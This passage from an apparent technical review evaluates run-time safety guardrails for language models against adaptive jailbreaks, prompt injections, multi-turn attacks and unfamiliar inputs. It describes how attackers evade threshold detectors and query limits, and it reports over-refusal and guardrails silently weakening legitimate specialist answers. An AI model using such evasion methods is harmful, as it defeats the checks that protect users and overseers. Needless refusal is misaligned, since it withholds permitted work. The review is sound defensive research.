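The closest counterpart to the image study is the main experiment by Nasr and colleagues, who attacked 12 defences for language models. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against two defences that reword or mark up the prompt, attack success rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. None of the 12 searches for a better response to each query, so the experiment doesn't test optimizers directly. It did include four classifiers that detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material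 the model reads. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. An optimizer guided by a similar classifier would probably have the same weakness.

### BarrierSteer and SaP under adaptive attack

Tran and colleagues ran an adaptive attack against SaP, BarrierSteer and several other defences, and left the steering on during the search. The table gives the attack's success rate in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated training runs.

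| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 67.3 ± 3.1 | 53.0 ± 23.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 74.0 | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 19.6 ± 2.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 72.0 | 76.0 ± 5.3 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62.0 | 63.3 ± 11.6 | 24.8 ± 1.8 |

Under adaptive attack, the success rate with SaP is within four percentage points of the rate with no defence on every model. SaP had cut the success rate of static attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 24% to 5%, so it lost nearly all of that protection once the attack could adapt to it. The same pattern appeared in the image study.

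BarrierSteer does much better on three of the models, but its result on Gemma-2-9B is poor, and the attack's 53% success rate there may be an underestimate. It is the lowest rate from seven strength settings, and the other six gave between 64% and 73%. Tran and colleagues also report both 64% and 54%, in separate experiments, for what appears to be the same setting on this model. Because the results vary this much, the evidence that BarrierSteer protects Gemma-2-9B from this attack is weak, although static attacks on it never succeeded. A cruder method that removes one fixed direction from the hidden state limited the attack's success rate to 32%, but the model lost a third of its accuracy on GSM8K.

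On Qwen2-1.5B, raising the strength setting from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the success rate of adaptive attacks from 56.8% to 24.8%, and a strength of 1.0 cut it to 2.7%. Static attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time at all of these settings, so an operator who tuned the guardrail on static attacks would see no reason to prefer one setting over another. But the highest strength also makes the model refuse most safe prompts, so much of the extra protection may come from refusing nearly everything.

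The low attack success rates for Llama-2-7B and Ministral-8B should be read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. The attack is an existing general method by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, who did not design it for BarrierSteer. A run took 30 to 40 minutes per model, whereas Nasr and colleagues consider a defence insecure even if breaking it takes a day of cluster time. The attack may also be fairly weak. It succeeded between 49% and 68% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defence that retrains the model, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with a different attack. The models and training differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. Tran and colleagues write that near-zero static attack success is not absolute robustness, and they call for attacks that take the steering into account more directly.

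### Inputs that look benign at one layer

Many steering methods first decide whether to intervene at all. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, considers those that decide by comparing the hidden state at one layer with a benign reference, such as a direction or subspace typical of harmless prompts. Such a method follows the rule

$$\text{intervene if and only if } a(h, R) < \tau,$$

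where $h$ is the hidden state, $R$ the benign reference, $a$ a measure of how well the two align and $\tau$ a threshold. Suppose that an attacker finds a prompt that leads to a harmful response while $a(h, R)$ stays at or above $\tau$. The defence then does nothing, however good its correction would have been. Checking again at every token doesn't help if each new state also passes.

Put this way, the argument is true almost by definition. The practical questions are whether such prompts exist for a given defence and how hard they are to find. Mitra ran experiments on this, but according to a notice added in November 2026, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The proof sketch relies on one of those results to show that a known type of attack produces such states, so only the conditional argument remains.

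That argument also applies to BarrierSteer, which reads one layer and leaves a state alone if its barriers accept it, and to TSA, which releases any first draft that scores below 0.1. A system that reads several layers is harder to fool because the prompt has to pass at all of them at once, but it has the same logical gap.

BarrierSteer's results at different strength settings hint at whether adaptive attacks got past its barriers without triggering them. A stronger correction helps only when a barrier fires. On Qwen2-1.5B, it stopped nearly all the adaptive attacks, so the barriers must have been firing on most of them, and the correction at low strength was too small. On Gemma-2-9B, adaptive attacks succeeded 66% of the time at the lowest strength and 67% at the highest, as expected if they were not triggering the barriers. Other explanations are possible, and counting how often the barriers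 fire during successful attacks would test this one.

A defence can avoid the problem by intervening every time, so that an attacker has no decision to influence. CounterSteer (Russinovich, 2026), a defence against prompt injections, subtracts a fixed vector from the hidden states of everything that an AI agent reads through its tools. But the fixed strength also limits the defence, and Russinovich found that some blandly worded injections still worked.

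### Randomness, secrecy and query limits

Randomness in a defence increased the computation attackers needed in the image study but added little safety. Defenders often cite it as one of the obstacles that real attackers face and laboratory tests remove, since an attack that works on one run may fail on the next. Croce and colleagues averaged 200 runs of ADP at each step of their attack, which took a lot of computation but still halved the reported accuracy. For another random defence, fixing the random numbers lowered robust accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%. Randomness can even help someone attacking a chatbot, who needs only one success. If a prompt works 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, sending it 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one harmful response.

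Keeping a defence secret also gives only limited protection. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs an agent a second time on a hidden dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about this check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Query limits are more promising, because automated attacks on text need many attempts. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all, and an operator could block an account long before that. Croce and colleagues suggest that a defender's extra computation could be an advantage if it forced the attacker to do even more. With TSA on Llama, 10,000 queries that each triggered a 12-second search would take about 33 hours if the attacker sent them one at a time. That would deter a casual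 attacker, but the operator would have to generate around 100,000 drafts in that time.

Limits also do little against attackers who practise elsewhere. Anyone can run an open model with a copy of the guardrail, search without restriction and send only the finished prompt to the real service. Skilled people also need fewer attempts. The competition run by Nasr and colleagues had more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario despite limited information and feedback. These obstacles are worth having, but a test that relies on them measures how much effort an attack takes. To interpret the result, an operator would need to know how much effort a determined attacker might make.

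### Which optimizers have faced adaptive attacks

Among the per-query safety optimizers, only SaP and BarrierSteer have been tested against adaptive attacks. The figures for the others, including TSA, Saffron-1 and Best-of-N, come from fixed prompts, and Ji and colleagues did not test InferenceGuard on jailbreaks. TSA's zero flagged responses on four models are therefore the same kind of evidence as SaP's results on fixed prompts, which did not hold up when attackers adapted.

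The evaluation of CounterSteer is a good model for closing this gap, although CounterSteer is a fixed edit and doesn't search. Russinovich tested it against three attackers, each with more knowledge than the last. The first saw only outputs, the second rebuilt the defence from its published recipe and attacked the copy, and the third had the exact vector and strength. If the third attacker does much better than the first, the defence depends on secrecy. Russinovich also required that the defended model fail to act no more often than the undefended one, so a defence can't achieve a low attack success rate by making the model refuse to do anything. A similar rule would exclude the highest strengths of BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B.

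Gradient attacks through CounterSteer's exact vector succeeded in at most 2 of 52 trials, while a search over wordings that used only outputs succeeded in 3 of 18. The samples are small and differ from each other, but the attacker with less knowledge did at least as well. Full access helps only if the attack can use it, so an evaluation needs several kinds of attack at each level of knowledge, including attacks by people.

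## Inputs unlike those the guardrail was built on

A guardrail can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Its designers train and tune it mostly on short English prompts, but its users may write in Hausa, carry on a conversation for fifty turns or ask the model to pay an invoice. Searching afresh for each query adapts only part of the guardrail to such inputs.

### Four parts that can fail

The safety score can misjudge a kind of harm unlike the examples it was trained on. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, whose user asks it to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount, but the user had authorized only a review. No single message reads as harmful, so a score trained on harmful text has little to detect.

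A boundary learned from hidden states can be in the wrong place for inputs unlike those it was learned from. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in English and pushed hidden states along it. A Qwen model then refused more harmful requests in Igala, a Nigerian language, but fewer in Arabic.

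A trade-off calibrated on sample prompts may not suit the prompts users actually send. LARA sets its weight on harm so that the average cost on the sample prompts stays within a budget. If users send riskier prompts, the average can exceed the budget even when the cost model scores every response correctly.

Finally, the model may be unable to produce a safe answer close to the one it was going to give, which is one explanation for Gemma's remaining failures under TSA. Faruna found a clearer case in African languages, where models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that were steered to refuse mostly replied that they were unsure of the language. A 70-billion-parameter model usually refused.

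Optimizing each query doesn't fix a bad score. Suppose the score is

$$H(x,y) = h(x,y) + e(x,y),$$

where $h$ is the true harm of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $e$ is the error. The search finds a different change for each $x$, but $H$ remains the same function throughout. If a draft has a true harm of 0.80 and an error of −0.75, it scores 0.05, and TSA returns it without searching. If a harmless draft has an error of 0.30, TSA rewrites it. More search can't correct either mistake, because the search sees only $H$.

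### Plain requests and disguised ones

Even a change in how users word their requests can affect how well a defence works. Saglam and Kalogerias tested four defences on Llama 3.1-8B with WildJailbreak's disguised requests and HarmBench's direct ones. The table gives the number of prompts whose responses the moderation service flagged.

| Defence | What it does | WildJailbreak (of 2,000) | HarmBench (of 400) |
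|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 218 | 17 |
| SmoothLLM | Scrambles characters in copies of the prompt and takes a vote | 122 | 13 |
| AdaSteer | Steers hidden states by an amount that depends on the input | 85 | 22 |
| RESTA | Adds noise to copies of the embeddings and takes a vote | 199 | 25 |
| TSA | Searches for embeddings that lower the moderation score | 0 | 0 |

All three methods compared with TSA reduced the number of flags on disguised requests. AdaSteer reduced it by 61%. The same reduction on HarmBench would have left about 7 flags, but AdaSteer left 22. Saglam and Kalogerias explain that SmoothLLM and RESTA work by disrupting fragile attack strings, which direct requests don't contain. AdaSteer's steering directions come from a fixed calibration set.

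The results don't establish that AdaSteer and RESTA make direct requests more dangerous. AdaSteer added only five flags in 400 prompts and RESTA only eight, and the paper gives no error bars. Some of the extra flags could also be refusals that repeat the request. The evidence is stronger that AdaSteer's benefit failed to carry over. TSA's zeros aren't comparable with the other results, because TSA optimizes the same score used to evaluate it.

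### New categories of harm

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all static attacks in its main test, which used 80 harmful behaviours absent from its training data. Tran and colleagues also tested whether a barrier trained on one category of harm works on others. They had trained 14 barriers for Qwen2-1.5B, one for each risk category in WildGuardMix. Merging all 14 cut harmful responses from 22.77% to 0.86%. When each barrier was used alone on new prompts from all 14 categories, an average of 4.74% of responses were harmful.

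The single-barrier result is good evidence of transfer. If the categories are equally represented, only a fourteenth of the inputs each barrier faced came from the category it was trained on. Even if it eliminated all harm in that category, harm would average just 5.1% across the other 13. This result also avoids a problem with the combined one. The formula for merging barriers can greatly exaggerate violations, but it returns a single barrier's value unchanged.

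A likely explanation is that a model's hidden states have something in common whenever it complies with a harmful request, whatever the subject. Fairly simple boundaries capture much of this common pattern. When Tran and colleagues replaced the neural networks with linear probes, 2.89% of responses were still harmful with the combined barriers.

But the experiment changes only the subject of the request, not the language, the length of the conversation or whether the model uses tools. Tests of related run-time defences suggest that these changes are harder to handle than a change of subject. The same HarmBench classifier labelled the training responses and judged the results, so a kind of harm that it can't detect would be missed in both.

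### New languages

Faruna's method corrects a hidden state $h$ by

$$h' = h + \max(0,\; \alpha - h\cdot v)\,v,$$

where $v$ is the refusal direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ is the lowest acceptable reading along it. This is the smallest change that raises the reading to $\alpha$, much like LiSeCo's correction. Its size depends on the hidden state, but its direction always comes from the same 150 English prompts.

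The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B at the highest strength, as percentages. Each language had about 100 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones.

| Language | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igala | 2 | 51 | 6 |
| Igbo | 22 | 60 | 10 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Hausa | 4 | 55 | 50 |
| Swahili | 2 | 13 | 12 |
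| Arabic | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The direction works reasonably well in Igala and Igbo. In Hausa and Swahili, the steered model refuses harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones, so steering has made it refuse more but hasn't made it much better at telling the two apart. These figures contradict the paper's abstract, which reports a loss of less than 8% on harmless prompts for this model.

The study is small, and some of its other numbers can't be right. On Llama-3-8B, for example, adding the reported improvement in Igbo to the starting refusal rate gives 110%. The same model refused up to 100% of harmless prompts after steering. The study is weak evidence about any one language, but it gives good reason not to assume that an English boundary will work in other languages.

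*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) had a more encouraging result. It identified neurons linked to safe behaviour in English and multiplied their activations by a constant greater than one, and harmful responses became less common in several languages. Multiplication strengthens only neurons that are already active, whereas adding a direction can move a hidden state that shows no sign of harm. This might explain why multiplication transferred better, though the experiments also differ in other ways. Both methods fix the direction or set of neurons in advance, whereas BarrierSteer and SaP use a learned boundary to compute a new direction for each hidden state, so these results apply to them only by analogy.

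### Long conversations

In a long conversation, a user can spread a harmful request over several turns, none of which looks harmful alone. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that compares a prompt's gradients with those of known harmful prompts, on 537 attack conversations written by people. The researchers scored overlapping groups of user turns and kept the highest score.

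The results depended heavily on which harmless conversations were used. A threshold set using 183 synthetic conversations on subjects such as cooking and travel flagged 8.74% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.85% of 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. With the real conversations in place of the synthetic ones, the chance that a random attack scored higher than a random harmless conversation fell from 98% to 76%.

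The real conversations were longer, which gave the detector more groups to score and more chances of a false alarm, but this isn't the main reason for the rise. False alarms still rose from 15% to 91% when each conversation was scored once as a whole. A few of the WildChat conversations contained jailbreak templates or similar text, but far too few to account for the 91% rate.

On Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each turn alone separated attacks from real conversations better than scoring the whole history, probably because harmless turns dilute the signal. On Qwen2.5-7B, scoring the whole history worked best, but no setting did much better than chance. The detector also failed on Crescendo, an automated attack that starts with innocent questions and gradually narrows them. When it scored turns in groups of three, successful Crescendo attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations.

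Sheta and Masoudi tested a detector, not an optimizer. If an optimizer used this detector to trigger its search, it would search on nine in ten ordinary conversations and miss many Crescendo attacks. An optimizer that scores responses has a better chance against Crescendo, because the harmful content usually appears in the model's reply, which this detector doesn't process.

Google DeepMind found a similar dilution problem within single prompts. A linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage affects the result less in a long prompt. Suppose the probe scores each of 20 harmful tokens at 5 and every other token at −1. The average is 0.2 in a prompt of 100 tokens and −0.99 in one of 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that use the highest scores instead of the average, which helped with long inputs. Training directly on long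 inputs cost over ten times as much for similar results. The new probes did not fully solve the problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

### Tool use

Jiao and Anderson built pairs of agent records to test whether guard models recognize unsafe tool use. The records in each pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in the description of the tool the agent called. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe record the higher score. On pairs that differed in harmful content, they were right more than 70% of the time.

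The information was present inside the models. A direction fitted to the hidden states ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly in the guard models. However, this direction was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content, which has a direct consequence for steering. If $w$ is the harmful-content direction and $v$ the tool-use direction, then moving a state $x$ along $w$ by any amount $c$ gives

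$$(x + cw)\cdot v = x\cdot v \quad \text{when } w\cdot v = 0.$$

A correction that removes every sign of harmful content can therefore leave the sign of unsafe tool use exactly as it was.

Training on both kinds of harm helps, but less on unfamiliar data. Jiao and Anderson trained a classifier on the hidden states of a Qwen model using six benchmarks. On new records from those benchmarks, it averaged 86.2 out of 100, against 62.3 for the best existing guard. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it, most of that lead disappeared: the classifier scored 65.7 and the best guard 61.1. An optimizer that used this classifier as its score would have the same weakness. It would also have to act before the agent's software executes a call, because redrafting the text afterwards wouldn't reverse an action such as a payment.

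One alternative is to replace the learned score with written rules. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tracks how data moves between an agent's tools and checks these movements against declared policies. When the agent breaks a policy, the system sends it feedback so that it can find a safe way to continue, much as a per-query optimizer looks for a safe alternative instead of just blocking. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed more tasks than without a defence. The rules don't depend on how a request is worded, but they cover only the harms that someone anticipated and wrote down.

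### Abilities can survive when safety doesn't

Standard benchmarks may not reveal these failures. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* distinguishes three things that steering should preserve: general abilities, closely related behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and that related behaviour under changed conditions. The study steered four models to refuse fewer harmless requests, then tested whether they still responded safely to harmful ones.

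The table shows results for a method designed to protect proper refusals. The method removes an over-refusal direction that is perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusals. Each cell gives the percentage before and after steering. The last column uses the same kind of harmful request, preceded by a jailbreak prompt.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | Safe responses to harmful requests | Safe responses with a jailbreak prefix |
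|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 7B | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3B | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2B | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The study found that jailbreak prefixes move the hidden states of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. Steering that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones that carry such a prefix. This effect does not appear in the first two columns of results, where the steering looks safe.

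The problem also occurs without deliberate attacks. In another of the study's experiments, steering models to rely more on information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant information. These results show that MMLU scores and plain harmful requests are not enough to test a steering method. However, we can't conclude from them that BarrierSteer or SaP makes jailbreaks easier, because the study's methods all use fixed directions and its refusal experiment steers models towards compliance.

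### Remedies for calibration mismatch

Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that LARA's calibrated weight may not suit prompts that differ from the calibration set. They address this with the cautious weight, which they get by resampling the calibration set, but they call this a heuristic and don't analyse it theoretically.

Resampling mainly accounts for chance variation in the calibration set. Suppose that, at the chosen weight, the average cost is −5 for ordinary prompts and 3 for risky ones. If 5% of the 2,000 calibration prompts are risky, the overall average is −4.6, comfortably within a budget of −4. Resampling would rarely produce a set with more than 6% risky prompts. But if 20% of real prompts are risky, the average is −3.4, which exceeds the budget. A kind of prompt missing from the calibration set will also be missing from every resample.

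Recalibrating on recent prompts would be a more direct remedy, and finding a new weight takes only minutes once the responses exist. Recalibrating would correct the weight but not the reward and cost models, which may also be wrong about the new prompts. The published results can't show how well either remedy works, because Chittepu and colleagues trained those models on BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and tested LARA on prompts from the same source.

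Saffron-1 deals with unfamiliar inputs by banning tokens that its scorer never encountered in training. Qiu and colleagues prove that training never adjusts the bias term, one of the numbers used to compute such a token's score, so it keeps its initial value.

The ban prevents the search from exploiting a meaningless high score, but it can make the guardrail less useful. Qiu and colleagues give non-English tokens as an example of what the scorer hasn't seen. If a user writes in a language other than English, the ban could remove most of the words needed for a good answer.

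### Harmless specialist requests

Specialists often need text that resembles harmful text. A toxicologist asks about lethal doses, and a security engineer asks how an attack works to learn how to stop it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* singles out cybersecurity as difficult because harmful prompts closely resemble common, valuable defensive ones. The researchers therefore trained their probes on harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, and gave false alarms the most weight when they chose thresholds.

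An optimizer can make a guardrail's mistakes harder to notice. Suppose an engineer asks for a script to check whether the company's own servers have a known flaw. The first draft contains a working test and scores 0.3 for harm. TSA would redraft it until the score fell below 0.1, perhaps by replacing the test with general advice about installing updates. A filter would have blocked the draft, and the engineer would have known to look elsewhere. The optimizer may instead return a fluent, polite answer that lacks the test the engineer needed.

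Overall error rates can hide this problem. If a guardrail spoils 1% of ordinary harmless requests and 30% of harmless security requests, and security makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate is only 1.3%. XSTest may also miss the problem, because it counts refusals, not weakened answers. An operator who serves specialists would need to collect harmless requests from their field and have someone who knows the subject compare the answers with and without the guardrail.

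## Comparison with safety training

A per-query safety optimizer uses extra computation each time a query needs it. Safety training uses computation before deployment to change the model's weights so that the first draft is more likely to be safe. A well-trained model might give the novelist the harmless scene without any search.

### What training changes

Preference training starts from people's judgements of which of two responses is better. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these judgements and then adjust the language model to increase its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model without a reward model, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

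Safe RLHF adds a cost model and a limit on harm. It starts from the same problem as LARA, but changes the language model's weights instead of choosing among finished responses.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a method that trains on hidden states. In the version that Tran and colleagues used, the loss is

$$c_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\max(0,\cos(h_0, h_\theta))\big] + c_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[\lVert h_0 - h_\theta\rVert_2^2\big],$$

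where $h_0$ is the original model's hidden state, $h_\theta$ is the trained model's, and $c_s$ and $c_r$ are weights. On harmful text, the first term pushes the new state away from the direction of the old one until the two are at right angles. The second term keeps states on benign text where they were. The model can then no longer continue a harmful response along its usual path.

The original paper found that the size of the hidden states often rises sharply once a circuit breaker acts, so a monitor can detect this rerouting. An operator could use that signal to trigger a run-time search, which would replace the interrupted response with a useful one.

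### Repairing one weakness

Some newer training methods target a single known attack. *ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) targets a simple one that puts a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking how people used to make a weapon. The attack succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B.

One safety-training method first finds the attention heads (components that carry information between token positions) that matter only when the attack works. It then trains multipliers that adjust these heads' outputs so that the model refuses. It fine-tunes the model on refusals with the multipliers in place and removes them afterwards, so the finished model takes no longer to run than the original.

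The table gives their results on Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. Over-refusal is the share of difficult but harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Training | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| DPO | 38 | 33.2 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3 | 80.3 | 67.7 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 84.8 | 68.2 |
| Multipliers only | 13 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
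| ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

ASGuard raised over-refusal from 29% to 67%, and from 13% to 71% on Qwen2.5-7B, although Park and colleagues describe it as minimizing over-refusal. Every method that cut the attack's success rate below 15% on Llama more than doubled over-refusal, so safety training faces the same trade-off as run-time methods.

The past-tense results may also overstate how well the training works, because the test requests appear to come from the same set of 100 used for training. Results on other attacks are better evidence. With the same trained model, the success rate of GCG fell from 15% to 1%, and that of another attack, LogiBreak, fell from 30% to 15%.

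The last stage of training repaired some of the damage done by the multipliers. On Gemma-2-9B, the multipliers alone lowered MMLU accuracy from 72.2% to 50.3%, while the fully trained model scored 72.2%. At least in this case, training the weights to work around an internal edit did less harm than leaving the edit in place.

### Keeping safety through later training

Training a model again for another purpose can weaken or undo its safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) cites earlier work in which training on as few as ten examples removed GPT-3.5's safeguards, and even harmless data weakened them.

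The usual remedy limits the average loss of safety, which has the same flaw as LARA's average budget. Suppose that 90 of 100 safety examples are unchanged and the other ten each get worse by 1. The average deterioration is only 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of examples that get noticeably worse:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > t\} \le a.$$

Here $\Delta_i$ measures how much less likely the model has become to give the safe answer to example $i$, $t$ is the largest acceptable decrease, and $a$ is the share of examples allowed to exceed it. They use $t = 0.1$ and $a = 0.05$, so the ten bad examples would exceed the allowed share.

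The method replaces this count with a smooth approximation that can be used in training. If the next training step would approach the limit too fast, the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this. The correction formula is the same as BarrierSteer's, with the model's weights in place of a hidden state. The method roughly doubles the time per training step but adds none at run time.

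In a severe test, three models were fine-tuned on ordinary tasks with harmful examples making up a large part of the data. On Qwen3.5-4B with a sentiment task, a moderation classifier flagged 54.6% of responses to harmful prompts after plain fine-tuning and 34.0% after fine-tuning with the limit. The figure before fine-tuning was 35.0%, so the method preserved the model's original level of safety.

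The limit couldn't add safety that the starting model lacked. Llama 3.1 8B started at 78.6%, where lower is safer, and the limit kept it close to that. The original Llama model scored 55.3%, so the study's own safety-training stage had made it less safe. The limit also lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on school mathematics from 63.3% to 26.7%.

### LARA against fine-tuned models

Chittepu and colleagues compared safety training with run-time choice on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and used the result as LARA's reference model and as the starting point for two kinds of safety training, Safe RLHF and SafeDPO. Safe RLHF had the same harm budget as LARA, and SafeDPO is a version of DPO that takes harm labels into account.

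Safe RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama, according to both the learned scorers and GPT-4o-mini. The learned scorers rated LARA with Best-of-N more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. GPT-4o-mini rated those two about equally but rated fine-tuned models higher than run-time methods overall. The paper's claim that Best-of-N comes close to fine-tuned models is therefore fair for SafeDPO but overstated for Safe RLHF.

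Best-of-N also generated 20 responses for every one it returned, while a fine-tuned model needs to generate only one. LARA still requires training a reward model and a cost model, which Chittepu and colleagues did on two A100 processors. It avoids the final training stage, for which Safe RLHF used four.

The gap remains partly because Best-of-20 can make a response at most 20 times as likely. If the reference model gives a good answer once in a thousand attempts, Best-of-20 returns it at most 2% of the time. Training has no such limit and could make that answer the usual one.

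### BarrierSteer against Circuit Breakers

Tran and colleagues compared BarrierSteer with Circuit Breakers on four models. The table gives the average success rate of static attacks and the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models refused, both as percentages.

| Model | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: Circuit Breakers | Attacks: BarrierSteer | Refusals: Circuit Breakers | Refusals: BarrierSteer |
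|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.50 | 9.91 | 0.00 | 34.53 | 32.00 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.19 | 30.19 | 0.83 | 16.27 | 20.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.06 | 6.70 | 1.28 | 42.40 | 43.36 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.89 | 23.88 | 0.66 | 26.53 | 29.44 |

BarrierSteer stopped far more attacks than safety training did on every model, with similar over-refusal. But on Gemma-2-9B, its lead was small under adaptive attack, at 53% against 56%.

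Circuit Breakers had no effect on two of the models, so the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Tran and colleagues trained it themselves, on the same data as BarrierSteer, for 150 steps of eight examples. They list one group of settings for all four models, whereas BarrierSteer's strength differed between models. Park and colleagues also got uneven results from Circuit Breakers, which stopped every past-tense attack on Llama 3.1 8B but only reduced the success rate from 51% to 47% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 38% to 36% on Gemma-2-9B.

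The method may suit some models better than others, or it may need careful tuning for each. Either way, BarrierSteer beat this version of Circuit Breakers, but that does not show that run-time correction beats training.

The effects on ability were mixed. Qwen2-1.5B scored 26.7% on GSM8K with Circuit Breakers and 13.0% with BarrierSteer, compared with 24.9% with neither. Gemma-2-9B's average score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 7.19 to 5.91 with Circuit Breakers and to 7.15 with BarrierSteer. The Circuit Breakers scores varied widely between training runs, so at least one run probably went badly wrong.

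BarrierSteer doesn't save much preparation time. On a machine with two H200 processors, training Circuit Breakers took less than an hour per model. For BarrierSteer on Gemma-2-9B, collecting hidden states took 45 to 60 minutes and training the barriers took another 5 to 10. BarrierSteer also adds computation to every response it checks, so the reason to use it has to be better protection or easier adjustment.

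### When training becomes cheaper

If training takes $G$ GPU-hours and a guardrail adds $e$ GPU-seconds to the average query, the two use the same computation after

$$n = \frac{3{,}600\,G}{e}$$

queries. For example, 100 GPU-hours is 360,000 GPU-seconds. At 1.3 extra GPU-seconds per query, training becomes cheaper after about 277,000 queries. A service with a million queries a day would get there in under seven hours, and one with a thousand a day would take about nine months.

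These inputs are illustrative, and the break-even point depends heavily on how often the guardrail searches. If only 1% of queries trigger a search of 12.2 seconds on one processor, the average extra processing time is 0.122 seconds per query and the break-even point rises to about 2.95 million queries. Frequent policy changes also favour the guardrail. An operator who had to repeat the 100 GPU-hours of training every month would need 277,000 queries a month to justify it at the original rate.

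The formula leaves out labelling and testing, and it assumes that both approaches protect equally well. It also doesn't count the time users wait when they trigger a search, a delay that training would avoid.

### Other practical differences

| | Safety training | Per-query optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation per query | None | From about 12% more generation time (BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B) to 20 responses instead of one (LARA) |
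| Changing the policy | Another training run | A new score, threshold or barrier |
| Access needed | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Samples for Best-of-N; model internals for embeddings and hidden states |
| Loss of ability | Small in most of the tests above, but severe in some | Depends on strength; BarrierSteer ranges from negligible to severe |
| Over-refusal | Up to 98.5% after fine-tuning on 30% refusals (Qwen2.5-7B) | Up to 77% with BarrierSteer on Qwen2-1.5B |
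| Weights run without the guardrail | Protection remains until further training removes it | No added protection |

The two over-refusal figures come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show which approach over-refuses less. If users complain, BarrierSteer's operator can at least lower its strength at run time, whereas a safety-trained model that refuses too much needs more training.

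A guardrail is easier to update than a safety-trained model, but how much easier depends on the change. LARA's operator can change the harm budget in minutes by recalibrating one number, but has to train a new cost model to change what counts as harmful. BarrierSteer's operator can add a barrier for a new category of harm without retraining the others, though someone still has to collect and label examples. After any new round of safety training, the developer has to retest the whole model, because changing its weights can affect responses on unrelated subjects.

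The clearest reason not to rely on a guardrail alone is that people can download a model's weights and run them without it. BarrierSteer is separate software, and without it 51% of the static attacks on Ministral-8B succeed. Safety training is part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. The method of Entesari and Fazlyab protects safety training only if the person doing the fine-tuning wants to keep it, because an attacker can leave out the method's limit.

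### Using both

Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer as complementary to preference training, and there is a good argument for this. A search succeeds more easily if the model already tends to produce safe responses. With Best-of-N, a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable response takes 299 samples if each response has a 1% chance of being acceptable, 29 if the chance is 10% and 5 if it is 50%. Training that raises the chance from 1% to 10% therefore cuts the number of samples needed to about a tenth, and the search can catch some of the failures that remain after training.

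The benefit will be smaller if safety training and the run-time guardrail use the same score. A model trained against a cost model may learn to write harmful responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, and a guardrail that uses the same cost model will pass them. A separate scorer trained on different data would be more likely to catch them.

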